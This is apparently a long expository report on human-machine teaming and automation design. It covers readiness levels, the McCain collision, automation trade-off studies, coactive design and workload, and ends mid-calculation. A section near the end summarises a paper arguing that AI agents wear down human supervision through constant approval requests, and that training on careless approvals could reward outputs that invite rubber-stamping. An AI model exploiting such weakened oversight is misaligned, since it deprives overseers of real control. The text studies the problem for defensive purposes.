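In large programmes, managers decide at approval gates whether a design may go on to the next stage. They often use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic idea to a system ready for use. In 2021 the American National Standards Institute approved a matching scale of human readiness levels. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* groups levels 1 to 3 as basic research and development, 4 to 6 as technology demonstrations, and 7 to 9 as full-scale testing, production and deployment.

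| Level | Evidence required, in brief | Example for the wingman pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic facts about the relevant human abilities | How many moving aircraft a person can keep track of |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines | A concept for how one pilot directs several aircraft |
| 3 | Requirements for human performance | Limits on mistaken and missed approvals |
| 4 | Models, tests of parts of the task, comparison of alternatives | Timelines for two, four and eight aircraft |
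| 5 | Evaluation of prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Pilots answer requests from a prototype |
| 6 | Demonstration of the mature design in a realistic setting | Full simulated missions with unannounced failures |
| 7 | Tests in the operating environment with representative users | Squadron pilots direct several real aircraft |
| 8 | Tests and approval of the completed system in missions | Whole units use the final software on exercises |
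| 9 | Successful use in operations, with monitoring | Records of mistaken and missed approvals in service |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* presents the scale as a way to express human readiness as a single number that people in any industry will understand. The number is most useful when compared with the technology readiness number, because a large difference between them is a warning. The US Air Force's new uncrewed aircraft are already in production, but there is little public evidence yet about how well one pilot can direct several of them. The levels mainly track how far the evaluation has progressed, however, so a high level is not very reassuring if the requirements written at level 3 were weak.

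### The argument for starting early

All of this costs time and money before there is much to show for it. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. The division of tasks between people and machines fixes much of what the people will have to do.
2. Later repairs are mostly limited to displays, training and procedures.
3. Such repairs cannot restore time or information that the design failed to provide.
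4. Engineers can foresee the problems early enough to prevent them.

The US Army's Comanche helicopter illustrates how the division of tasks can determine people's work. In the 1980s the Army wanted to know whether one person could both fly a new scout helicopter and fight with it. Researchers used a workload model to count the occasions on which the crew would have more to do than they could manage. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, gives the results:

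| | One-person crew | Two-person crew |
|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 263 | 43 |
| With automation | 10 | 0 |

The Army chose two seats, although the two-seat version would need 12% more maintenance support. The counts are predictions, and nobody built the one-seat version to check them. Researchers also dispute how well anyone can predict the effects of a particular division of tasks. But it is hard to deny that a pilot without a crewmate has to do the crewmate's tasks or leave them to the machine.

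Booher's other cases suggest that later repairs can go beyond displays, training and procedures. During an upgrade of the Apache helicopter, engineers found that new brackets would prevent the seats from collapsing safely in a crash. They fixed this for less than $10,000 by changing one bracket and a control panel.

The Fox, a vehicle that detects chemical and nuclear contamination, had a more fundamental problem. The Army had cut its crew from four to three, and the new version failed its operational test. Human factors specialists spent four months and about $60,000 on modelling, and redesigned the rear of the vehicle so that one person could do the work of two positions. According to Booher, this saved the programme from cancellation. However, the Fox was still in testing, and late repairs cost more when people have built more around the mistake.

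### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. Its crew controlled the steering and engines through a touch-screen system that the Navy had bought partly so that fewer sailors could run the bridge. The ship was not steering itself, so the accident did not involve a fully autonomous system, but the crew lost track of which station had control and had about three minutes to find out before the collision.

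Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for ProPublica. The captain ordered one sailor to steer and another to take over the speed controls. During the change, the steering also moved to the second sailor's station, and neither noticed. Each screen indicated this with a small box of green text. The first sailor turned the wheel, saw no effect and reported a loss of steering. The controls for the two propellers had also become separated, so when the second sailor reduced speed, only the left propeller slowed and the ship swung to the left. The officers concentrated on the steering and could not understand why the ship was turning. The collision came 199 seconds after the first report.

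The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found nothing wrong with the steering machinery. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* notes that steering control was available throughout. According to the board's findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing an emergency button at the helm would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. Many of the crew wrongly believed the button sent control to the back of the ship.

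The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reported from the investigation that the destroyer could still have cleared the tanker until about 30 seconds before impact. This left the crew almost 170 seconds, which was plenty of time to press a button. They mainly lacked the information they needed to know that they should press it.

The board found that the touch-screen controls' design made the crew's errors more likely. Its report, quoted by Task & Purpose, says that physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback" and make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed. But the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. A crew who knew what the button did would probably have recovered. So training can sometimes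 make up for a display that presents information badly, although training may have been less reliable on this bridge, where the sailor at the second station was acutely fatigued.

The Navy began its repairs with procedures and training. It sent every destroyer instructions on transferring control, and later required captains to certify that their crews could do it. It also decided to bring back physical throttles, which sailors had overwhelmingly asked for. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Adm. Bill Galinis described the change as almost a kit that would be relatively easy to install. Even so, the Navy scheduled the first installation for the summer of 2020, three years after the collision, and planned to spend seven years refitting 32 ships. Most crews would therefore have to rely on better training for years.

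Galinis said that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so testers apparently had no such requirement to check the design against. In the system's normal mode, both sailors had to confirm a transfer of steering. The designers had removed this step from the backup mode so that sailors elsewhere could take control if an attack destroyed the bridge. Analysts using STPA would have asked what could happen if somebody took the steering when the helmsman did not expect it.

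The captain's routine use of the backup mode would have been harder to predict. He used it because he had lost faith in the normal mode after months of false alarms. Miller and colleagues report that two other captains in Japan agreed with him that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. An engineer could have learned about this by interviewing captains after the installation, but probably not from the plans alone.

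### How the Army calculated the Comanche savings

Advocates of early human factors work often cite the Comanche because the Army applied it from the beginning and quantified the benefits. The Army gave human factors and training 17.5% of the weight when it chose a contractor, and sent experienced soldiers to work alongside the designers. Booher reports that this would avoid $3.29 billion in costs over 20 years for an investment of $74.9 million, a return of about 44 to 1. Of that, $2.67 billion would come from needing fewer people, $0.44 billion from personnel and training, and $0.18 billion from safety. The design would also prevent 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries.

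The analysts reached these figures by comparing the Comanche with the older Kiowa and Cobra helicopters it was due to replace. They assumed that all the helicopters would fly the same amount and put the number of people each one needed into an Army cost model. They took maintenance hours for the older aircraft from an Army regulation and those for the Comanche from the programme's own requirements, so the savings depended on a helicopter still in development meeting its targets. To estimate the safety benefits, they reviewed past accidents and judged which ones the new design would have prevented.

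The comparison also overstates the effect of human factors work. A new helicopter with a new engine would probably need less maintenance than its predecessors even without special attention to the people who maintain it. The right comparison is with a Comanche designed in the ordinary way, which does not exist. Booher acknowledges that the analysts could not always separate the effect of human factors from related work on reliability and logistics. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004 after spending about $9 billion, adjusted for inflation, as an Army general told Breaking Defense (2021). No fleet ever delivered the savings, though the cancellation does not show that the human factors work was bad.

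Booher also compares the Comanche with the Apache upgrade, where the estimated return on later changes was only 22 to 1. The Apache figure is not sound enough to make this comparison useful evidence for starting early. The contractor had estimated savings of $16.8 million for 5 of the 80 problems it fixed, and Booher multiplied by 16 to cover all 80. But a chart from the study labels the five "high payoff", and one of them accounts for more than half of the savings, so fixing the other 75 may well have saved much less on average. A lower Apache figure would increase the Comanche's advantage, but the Comanche's own figure is too doubtful for the ratio between them to mean much.

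The smaller results are more convincing. Reporting a group of targets took 34 steps in one of the older helicopters and 5 in the Comanche design, a difference anyone can verify by counting. Maintenance specialists also persuaded the designers to change a rotor blade that already met the government's specifications. The extra work took 395 hours and probably cost less than $50,000. The estimated saving of $150 million is uncertain, but even a thousandth of it would cover the cost.

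### Software updates, changing work and learning systems

The argument for starting early may be weaker for software that an air force can update often than for helicopters. If pilots cannot keep up with requests to fire, a new version could combine the requests or send fewer of them. Updates can therefore change the division of tasks, which the argument treats as fixed. But they cannot add a seat, a sensor or more capacity on the radio link. They can also create work for people. On the Navy's destroyers, the contractor kept improving the touch-screen system, so the controls could differ from one ship to the next.

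The National Academies committee saw clear benefits in building software in short cycles, since users can correct the developers' misunderstandings early. But it worried that teams working on small pieces may miss what the whole system needs. It cited a recommendation for a "sprint 0", a longer period of analysis before the short cycles begin. It also called for testing with users before any update that changes what people see or how the system behaves.

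A second objection is that the work changes once the system exists. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson called this the task-artifact cycle, in which people's tasks shape the tool and the tool then changes the tasks. Nobody has spent a year directing these aircraft from a fighter, so pilots interviewed now are partly guessing. The early analysis will be wrong in places, as it probably would have been about the captain's use of the backup mode.

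This is a reason to repeat the analysis after the system enters service and to avoid contracts that make its first results hard to change. It is a weaker reason to wait, because pilots who face a ratio of 1.8 will adapt most easily by approving requests without checking them.

Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a system's behaviour may change after testing. Engineers may retrain the software, or the conditions in which it is used may change. For example, a model that learned to recognise targets in one region may do badly in another. In 2022 the committee found that the Department of Defense had no system for regularly checking for such changes. If pilots pass the test in the sample requirement with one version of the software, they may not pass it with the next.

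This weakens every approval gate, including late ones. The remedy is to keep the test scenarios, rerun them for each important change, and monitor the system in service. Somebody has to plan for this early, because the aircraft must record what the machine requested, what the pilot saw and how the pilot answered.

### Whether AI developers follow the practice

The committee found that developers of AI systems often skipped human-systems integration and seldom studied the context of use. It attributed this partly to many of them working in research laboratories or for makers of consumer apps, where human-systems integration is rarely practiced. One of its examples is a system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The researchers learned why only by going there. The committee contrasted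 this with successful clinical tools, whose developers had worked iteratively with users throughout.

It is hard to say how much has changed since then, because the committee's finding was a judgement rather than a repeatable count. Official policy is a poor guide. A Department of Defense directive says that planning for human-systems integration "will begin in the early stages of the program life cycle", and *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2023) tells engineers to validate features with end users frequently. But the department already had such policies when the committee found the practice missing. By 2025 it was also adopting the human readiness levels as a standard, which will matter only if managers are willing to delay a programme whose level is too low.

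The Air Force's recent experiments, the DASH sprints, are better evidence of change because they bring software teams into much closer contact with users than the committee described as typical. But the Air Force's public accounts do not describe the longer analysis the committee wanted before such sprints, so it may have improved its contact with users more than its early planning.

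## Dividing the work between person and machine

Designers who want to settle the division of tasks early must predict how people will perform under it. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, working on air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. In principle, a designer could use the list to give each task to whichever does it better. H. E. Price objected in 1985 that methods like this need large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of the new design, and that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning quoted Price in their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and argued that this was still true. It is certainly true of the wingman concept, since no public figures show how long a fighter pilot takes to check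 another aircraft's target in combat.

One way around the shortage is to look for patterns that hold across many designs, so that a designer can borrow results from other systems. This requires a general way to describe how much of the work a machine does.

### Four stages, with levels in each

A machine can help at four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out this scheme in 2000. At each stage the machine can do a little or a lot, and researchers call this its level of automation. For the uncrewed aircraft, the levels might look like this:

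| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The aircraft sends every radar contact and highlights the new ones | The aircraft sends only the contacts its software rates as important |
| Analysing information | The display lists what each sensor detected | The software combines the readings into one label, such as "hostile" |
| Choosing an action | The software offers several targets and the pilot picks one | The software picks a target and goes ahead unless the pilot vetoes it |
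| Carrying it out | The pilot steers the aircraft into position and fires | The aircraft flies into position and fires |

The levels can vary from stage to stage. In a hospital, software might produce a complete diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or the reverse.

The degree of automation combines stages and levels. One design has a higher degree than another if its machine works at a higher level, at a later stage or at more stages, and does no less anywhere else. This definition ranks designs without measuring how much more automated one is than another.

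Some pairs of designs cannot be ranked by how much they automate. For example, the software in one design might give every contact a firm label and leave the choice of target entirely to the pilot, while the software in another might offer only a rough identification but suggest a target. The first automates more of the analysis and the second more of the choice, so ranking them would require a common unit for analysis and choice, which nobody has.

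Practitioners have run into this difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 US aviation report on airlines that had written policies around a simple ladder of automation levels. Several abandoned the ladder because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, in combinations that do not fit a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

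Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had a similar experience with data from a nuclear plant simulator. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by adding up how often and how long the automatic controllers, protection systems and programs were active. They could not match the experts' judgement, and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

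### The routine-failure trade-off in 18 experiments

*The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) starts from the premises that automation helps, that it can fail, and that people may respond poorly when it does. Under the routine-failure trade-off, both the help and the harm grow with the degree of automation. This trade-off is also called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

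In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this claim by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included process control, air traffic control and directing uncrewed aircraft. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs once by degree of automation and once by results, treating two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They ranked results because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes.

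They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranks. To calculate it, take every possible pair of designs. A pair agrees if the more automated design also scored higher, and disagrees if it scored lower. If there are no ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Three designs make three pairs:

- all three agree: (3 − 0) ÷ 3 = 1
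- two agree and one disagrees: (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33
- all three disagree: (0 − 3) ÷ 3 = −1

If the most automated design beats the other two, and those two don't differ, then two pairs agree and one is tied. The usual formula that corrects for ties gives 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.82, which is the value for two of the experiments on routine performance.

Averaged across the experiments, the results were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau with degree of automation | p (one-tailed) |
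|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the trade-off predicts, but only the benefit in routine work is well supported. The tests were one-tailed, which is defensible for a prediction with a stated direction. With two-tailed tests, the p-values would double, and the results for failure and awareness would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The workload results also varied between experiments. With higher degrees of automation, workload was clearly lower in six experiments, clearly higher in two, and no different in four. Automation can add work because somebody has to set it up and watch it.

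Tau also measures how consistently results follow the degree of automation, not how large the differences are. A design that makes recovery 2% slower counts the same as one that makes it twice as slow, if both differences are statistically significant. A real but modest effect counts as zero if the experiment was too small for it to reach significance.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

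Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Experience of the task, the number of simultaneous tasks and the type of display made no visible difference, though a difference would have been hard to see with so few experiments. The trade-off was stronger in the six experiments where the less automated design only helped to gather or analyse information and the more automated one also helped to choose the action. There, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90.

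The researchers explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Someone who chooses each action has to keep thinking about the state of the system, and so has a more up-to-date understanding of it when the automation stops. They advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also rejected the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they saw no point below which adding automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

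The boundary is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is too weak to establish it, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from a group that included Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), an older experiment among the 18, also fits the boundary poorly. Thirty people controlled a changing simulated system, with the work divided between person and machine in many ways. Having the machine carry out actions helped most in normal operation and hurt recovery after a failure, as the trade-off predicts. But people had higher awareness and lower workload when the machine chose among the options. Performance was worse when the person and the machine generated options together than when either did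 so alone, so sharing a stage is not necessarily a good compromise.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection to the meta-analysis was that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks they had just learned. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else. In one, airline pilots' routine performance improved with more automation. In another, air traffic controllers did significantly better with an automated aid while it worked, but the meta-analysis recorded no effect on any outcome for them. The other two tested military personnel, with one group working outside its expertise and the other on a futuristic task. Routine performance got worse with more automation in one of these experiments and did not change in the other. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers provided a result for performance after a failure, so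 the meta-analysis contained almost no evidence on how professionals recover.

The two researchers had better-matched data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden project in Norway, which has a full-scope simulator (one that reproduces the whole plant). Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators used a computer system that guides people through written procedures. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, starting from fully manual.

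The crews first spent about half an hour testing the reactor's pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then triggered the relief valves, including the faulty one, and an automatic reactor shutdown later triggered them again. Each time, the crew needed to close another valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the predicted trade-off. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault, and concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the trade-off to complex work.

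Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed two other simulator studies. In an earlier experiment with automated procedures, routine work became more efficient and performance did not measurably suffer after a failure. However, the participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the system. In a 2009 study, automation brought a whole plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Researchers searched the recordings for times when the operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

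### Five objections and the answers to them

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested the trade-off. They argued that a valve in the plant had stuck, but the procedure system had neither stopped working nor given wrong advice, so more help from it might well improve the handling of the faulty valve. The experimenters answered that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, which could not go on to the next step. This is a realistic way for automation to stop being useful, and even some later critics accepted it as representative. But it doesn't show what crews would do if the system gave them a wrong instruction with no sign of uncertainty.

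The experiment also did not measure routine performance, as its authors stated. It could therefore test whether automation hurts people when something fails, but not whether that harm comes in exchange for a benefit.

The dispute over awareness concerns what the crews had to report, which was how important various plant readings had been in each scenario. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the meta-analysis had also been liberal about what counted as awareness, for instance by treating following a machine's wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the ratings a better measure. The reported rise in awareness is probably the least reliable of the experiment's findings.

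Wickens and colleagues gave more weight to the operators' opinions. With more automation, crews reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop difficulties, and these effects were statistically strong. Jamieson and Skraaning considered performance better evidence, and suggested that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with new automation. Experienced operators may notice a problem that a study of eight crews is too small to detect, or they may dislike a system that does part of their job.

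The last objection was that a test with eight crews may miss a real effect. The experimenters added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated a 94% chance of detecting an effect with the larger data set. This calculation assumes an effect of a certain size, so the result is better evidence against a large loss than against a small one.

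The argument resumed in 2024 with little new data. Critics noted that a valve stuck in every scenario, so crews could hardly have been surprised after the first. The experimenters replied that many crews still failed to find the right response or found it late. Critics also pointed to 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In more than half of them, pilots were out of the loop or had lost awareness. These cases show that the problem occurs among professionals, but not that it gets worse with more automation, because nobody counted the flights on which pilots with the same automation recovered without trouble.

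Both sides agreed that experiments should use more realistic failures. Many researchers still start from the trade-off. The 2025 paper *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* treats slow or inaccurate recovery as more likely when a higher degree of automation fails, and links such recovery to poorer awareness.

### What survives the dispute

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported. The claim that automation worsens people's performance after a failure is reasonably well supported for those who have recently learned a laboratory task, but unsettled for professionals in complex systems. Wickens and colleagues wrote that the extent of this effect in real work remains open. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that an expert crew will recover badly when highly automated equipment fails, and certainly not that it will recover well.

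Even a certain trade-off would not tell a designer which degree to choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software fails in 10 of 1,000 engagements:

| | Pilot chooses the target | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 990 routine engagements | 99 | 40 |
| Failures the pilot does not recover from, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, the software should choose, since the total falls from 102 to 47. But letting the software choose avoids 59 routine mistakes while adding 4 unrecovered failures, so the pilot should choose if an unrecovered failure does more than about 15 times (59 ÷ 4) as much harm as a routine mistake. Shooting down a friendly aircraft could easily be more than 15 times as harmful as missing a target. None of these numbers can be obtained from rank correlations, so Price's objection applies here too. The design team has to measure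 them for its own system, in simulations where the software sometimes fails.

Time pressure may also allow software that only analyses information to effectively make the choice. For example, software may label a contact "hostile" and leave the pilot to choose whether to fire. With a few seconds to decide and no time to check the label, the pilot will probably do what it implies. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the decision to fire, but had little to base it on except the computer's classification. A designer who keeps the choice with a person to preserve their awareness must also leave that person enough time to make it.

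### Designing how people and machines depend on each other

A degree of automation describes how much the machine does, but not how the person and machine work together. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with a single one that communicates on behalf of the rest. They also needed to know whether one crew member should handle that communication privately or the whole crew should be able to follow it. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels of automation.

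Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed for robots, starts from the ways people and machines depend on each other. Designers break the work into small tasks. For each task, they ask whether the person or the machine could do it, how reliably, and how the other could help. A drone's software might identify most aircraft well but do poorly on one with an unusual paint scheme, which a pilot would recognise at once from a picture. The designers would then add a way to send the pilot the picture, even though the software normally does the job alone.

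The method examines three properties in both directions:

| | What the pilot needs from the aircraft | What the aircraft needs from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observability: each can see the other's relevant state | Its target, its evidence and its remaining fuel | Whether the pilot is free to answer or is evading a missile |
| Predictability: each can anticipate the other well enough to rely on it | What it will do if no answer comes | Standing rules about which targets the pilot will approve |
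| Directability: each can influence what the other does | A way to stop an attack or change its target | A way to draw the pilot's attention to a decision |

These exchanges take time, and every extra aircraft adds more of them. Coactive design distinguishes help that a task requires from help that only improves the result. Under severe time pressure, most of the pilot's help has to be optional, and the aircraft needs a safe way to continue or withdraw without it.

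Johnson's team used the approach in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and came second in the 2015 final. This shows that skilled engineers can build a capable system this way. The competition was not a controlled comparison, though, since the teams also differed in their robots, software and operators.

### Fourteen rules for joint activity

Coactive design asks engineers to analyse each task. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer something quicker, a list of fourteen rules of thumb for judging a display or a prototype. They group the rules by five things that people and machines must do together:

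| Shared function | What the design should provide | Example for the wingman pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals that stand out from each other; data arranged so that patterns appear | A drone leaving formation is visible without an alarm |
| Making sense of them | Displays as rich as the real situation; data shown with its past and expected values | Fuel appears next to the amount planned for this point |
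| Adapting | No more interruption than necessary; control that people can take back; freedom to be more or less involved | The pilot can take over one drone and leave the rest alone |
| Shifting perspective | Overview and detail together; easy movement between views | The pilot can open one target without losing the wider picture |
| Coordinating | Explanations of how the machine works in general and why it made this decision; clear modes; predictable behaviour; signs that the machine has misread the situation | The display shows that the drone is relying on an old identification |

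The rule about interruption includes a scale of how strongly a machine intervenes, from showing neutral information to taking control. Jalaeian and colleagues put filtering in the same category as recommending, because hiding information as irrelevant already makes a judgement for the user. The four-stage scheme puts filtering in the first stage and recommending in the third. The interruption scale seems more useful for the wingman display, since a pilot can question a bad recommendation but will not know about a contact the software left out.

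The last rule in the table is also hard to follow. A machine often cannot detect that its interpretation of the world is wrong, so people can't rely on it to warn them. The display has to show that interpretation next to other evidence so that a person can see the mismatch, but a pilot with eight aircraft and a few seconds may not have time to look.

Some of the rules conflict with the concept. One is that people must be able to take full control of the automation, and another is that they should be able to do the task without fully using it if necessary. But a pilot flying a fighter cannot fly eight other aircraft by hand, and the failures Bainbridge describes that last only a few seconds leave no time for anyone to take over. In such cases a designer can let people set limits in advance or stop an action, but can't guarantee them full control.

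Jalaeian and colleagues based the rules on a review of 120 articles and revised them twice. Eight practitioners first applied a draft to five designs, and then thirteen others each used a new version to score two technologies. These trials tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules. Nobody has yet shown that following them improves the performance of the people who use the resulting systems, and the researchers call for such tests. The rules therefore have less experimental support than the trade-off, whose weaknesses helped make alternatives attractive. They are still useful as a checklist, because a team can use them to find within hours, for example, that its display doesn't show what a drone will do next.

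### Changing the division while people work

The division of tasks can change during a mission. In adaptive automation, the machine takes over more of the work when the person needs help and gives it back later. The trigger may be an event, such as a missile launch, or a sign that the person is struggling. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a version for air traffic control that uses the controller's brain signals. The paper also warns against the "substitution myth", the assumption that a machine can take over part of a person's job without changing the rest.

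In principle, adjusting the division of work to the workload could reduce the routine-failure trade-off. The pilot would choose targets during quiet periods, and so stay familiar with the situation, and the software would make some of the choices when requests arrived too fast.

A pilot is often overloaded because something unusual has happened, and the software may handle unusual situations worst. Adaptation could then give the software more authority at a bad moment and leave the pilot unaware of what it did. In three experiments with 40 participants each, researchers found that workload stayed higher for a while after a task had moved between manual and automatic control. A system that switches back and forth could therefore add to the workload it is meant to reduce.

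The machine also has to detect which kind of help a person needs. Someone who is looking at the right information but has too much to do may benefit from handing over a task. Taking work away from someone who has time but is looking in the wrong place could make matters worse. Both people may perform equally poorly, so performance alone is a weak trigger for shifting work to the machine.

Automation is only one way to adapt, although it has received the most attention, according to *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*. That review describes an interface designed to help people who supervise several uncrewed aircraft catch up after an interruption, by showing either a short replay of recent events or a timeline with the important ones marked. This kind of help leaves the decisions to the person and tries to restore the information they need to make them. The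 designer must still allow time for the person to watch the replay.

A simpler arrangement lets the person decide when to hand over work, within limits chosen beforehand. This avoids surprising changes, but deciding is one more task, and a busy pilot may do it too late. For the wingman concept, a few divisions of work, agreed before the mission and changed by one clear command, seem easier to test than software that continually judges the pilot's state.

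### Software agents and the people who supervise them

Software agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, raise the same questions in office work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current designs weaken the human supervision they depend on. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and it asks for approval so often that the user gradually stops examining the requests. Because the user also does less of the underlying work, their ability to recognise mistakes declines.

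So far, this is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. Autopilots in Bainbridge's time did not learn from their pilots' inattention. The loop is still a hypothesis, and the paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and users' accounts.

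Mitchell and colleagues suggest changes to both the software and the organisation around it. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or review a finished block of related changes instead of approving each step. Employers could rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work unaided, and plant known errors to test whether supervisors still catch them. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring supervisors this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

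They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that somebody is supposed to authorise as they happen. They reply to those who expect better explanations to solve the problem that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long supervision wears down. This second reply is persuasive for someone who approves requests all day, but weaker for occasional users, who may have the attention to read a good explanation.

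Many of the remedies require the agent to be able to wait. A programmer can usually leave a proposed change unapproved overnight and can often reverse it if it is wrong, but a pilot with 20 seconds to approve a shot cannot delay the decision or undo it. For work at that pace, the most useful remedy is a firm limit on what the machine may do without approval, written before the mission and narrow enough that the pilot can make a real decision on the few requests that still come through.

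## Cognitive load: what it is, how it is predicted and how it is measured

Cognitive load, or workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A pilot who has enough time to answer every request may still not have enough attention, and a pilot with no spare capacity will miss the next unexpected event.

### Difficulty, time pressure, stress and fatigue

Cognitive load depends on both the difficulty of the task and the person doing it. The same crosswind landing may take up nearly all of a student pilot's attention but little of an experienced captain's.

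Time pressure often raises cognitive load, but either can be high without the other. Someone who has two minutes to close twenty valves by hand is under great time pressure but has little to think about. An engineer with all afternoon to trace an obscure fault may be thinking as hard as they can.

Stress is a response to threat or high stakes, and a pilot can feel it while waiting for take-off with nothing to do. Fatigue builds up over time and reduces available capacity, so a routine task can produce a high load at the end of a long night.

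Researchers can't observe mental capacity directly, so they infer load from what people report, how their bodies react and how well they do a second task. These measures often give conflicting results. The reasoning can also become circular. If the only evidence that a crew was overloaded is that it made mistakes, overload can't explain the mistakes. The concept is useful only if researchers can use it to make predictions, such as which tasks a person will struggle to combine.

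### Why two visual tasks compete

In the early 1980s, Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity. Which pools a task uses depends on whether it involves seeing or hearing, whether its material is spatial or verbal, and whether the person is taking in and considering information or responding. Two tasks interfere with each other more when they use the same pools. Because steering requires vision, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them.

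Part of the explanation is simply that eyes can point at only one place at a time. If two displays are already side by side, turning one of them into speech may help little. The listener also has to remember speech, and it may interrupt a visual task at a bad moment. Tasks that use different senses can still compete for thought. For example, a hands-free phone conversation slows drivers' reactions even though their eyes and hands are free.

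A fighter pilot who is already watching a display and the sky would probably notice a spoken request from an uncrewed aircraft more easily than another flashing symbol. But checking the target's location is still a visual and spatial task, however the request arrives.

### A quiet shift with one bad minute

Too little load also harms performance. People with almost nothing to do become drowsy, let their thoughts wander or find something else to do. Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested in 2002 that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Drivers in their simulator answered questions on a second display whenever they had attention to spare. As the car took over more of the driving, they gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at that display. This fits the suggestion, but the drivers may simply have relaxed because nothing was urgent.

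Suppose an operator spends 59 minutes of an hour on monitoring that needs 20% of their capacity, and one minute on a fault that would need 150%. The average demand is:

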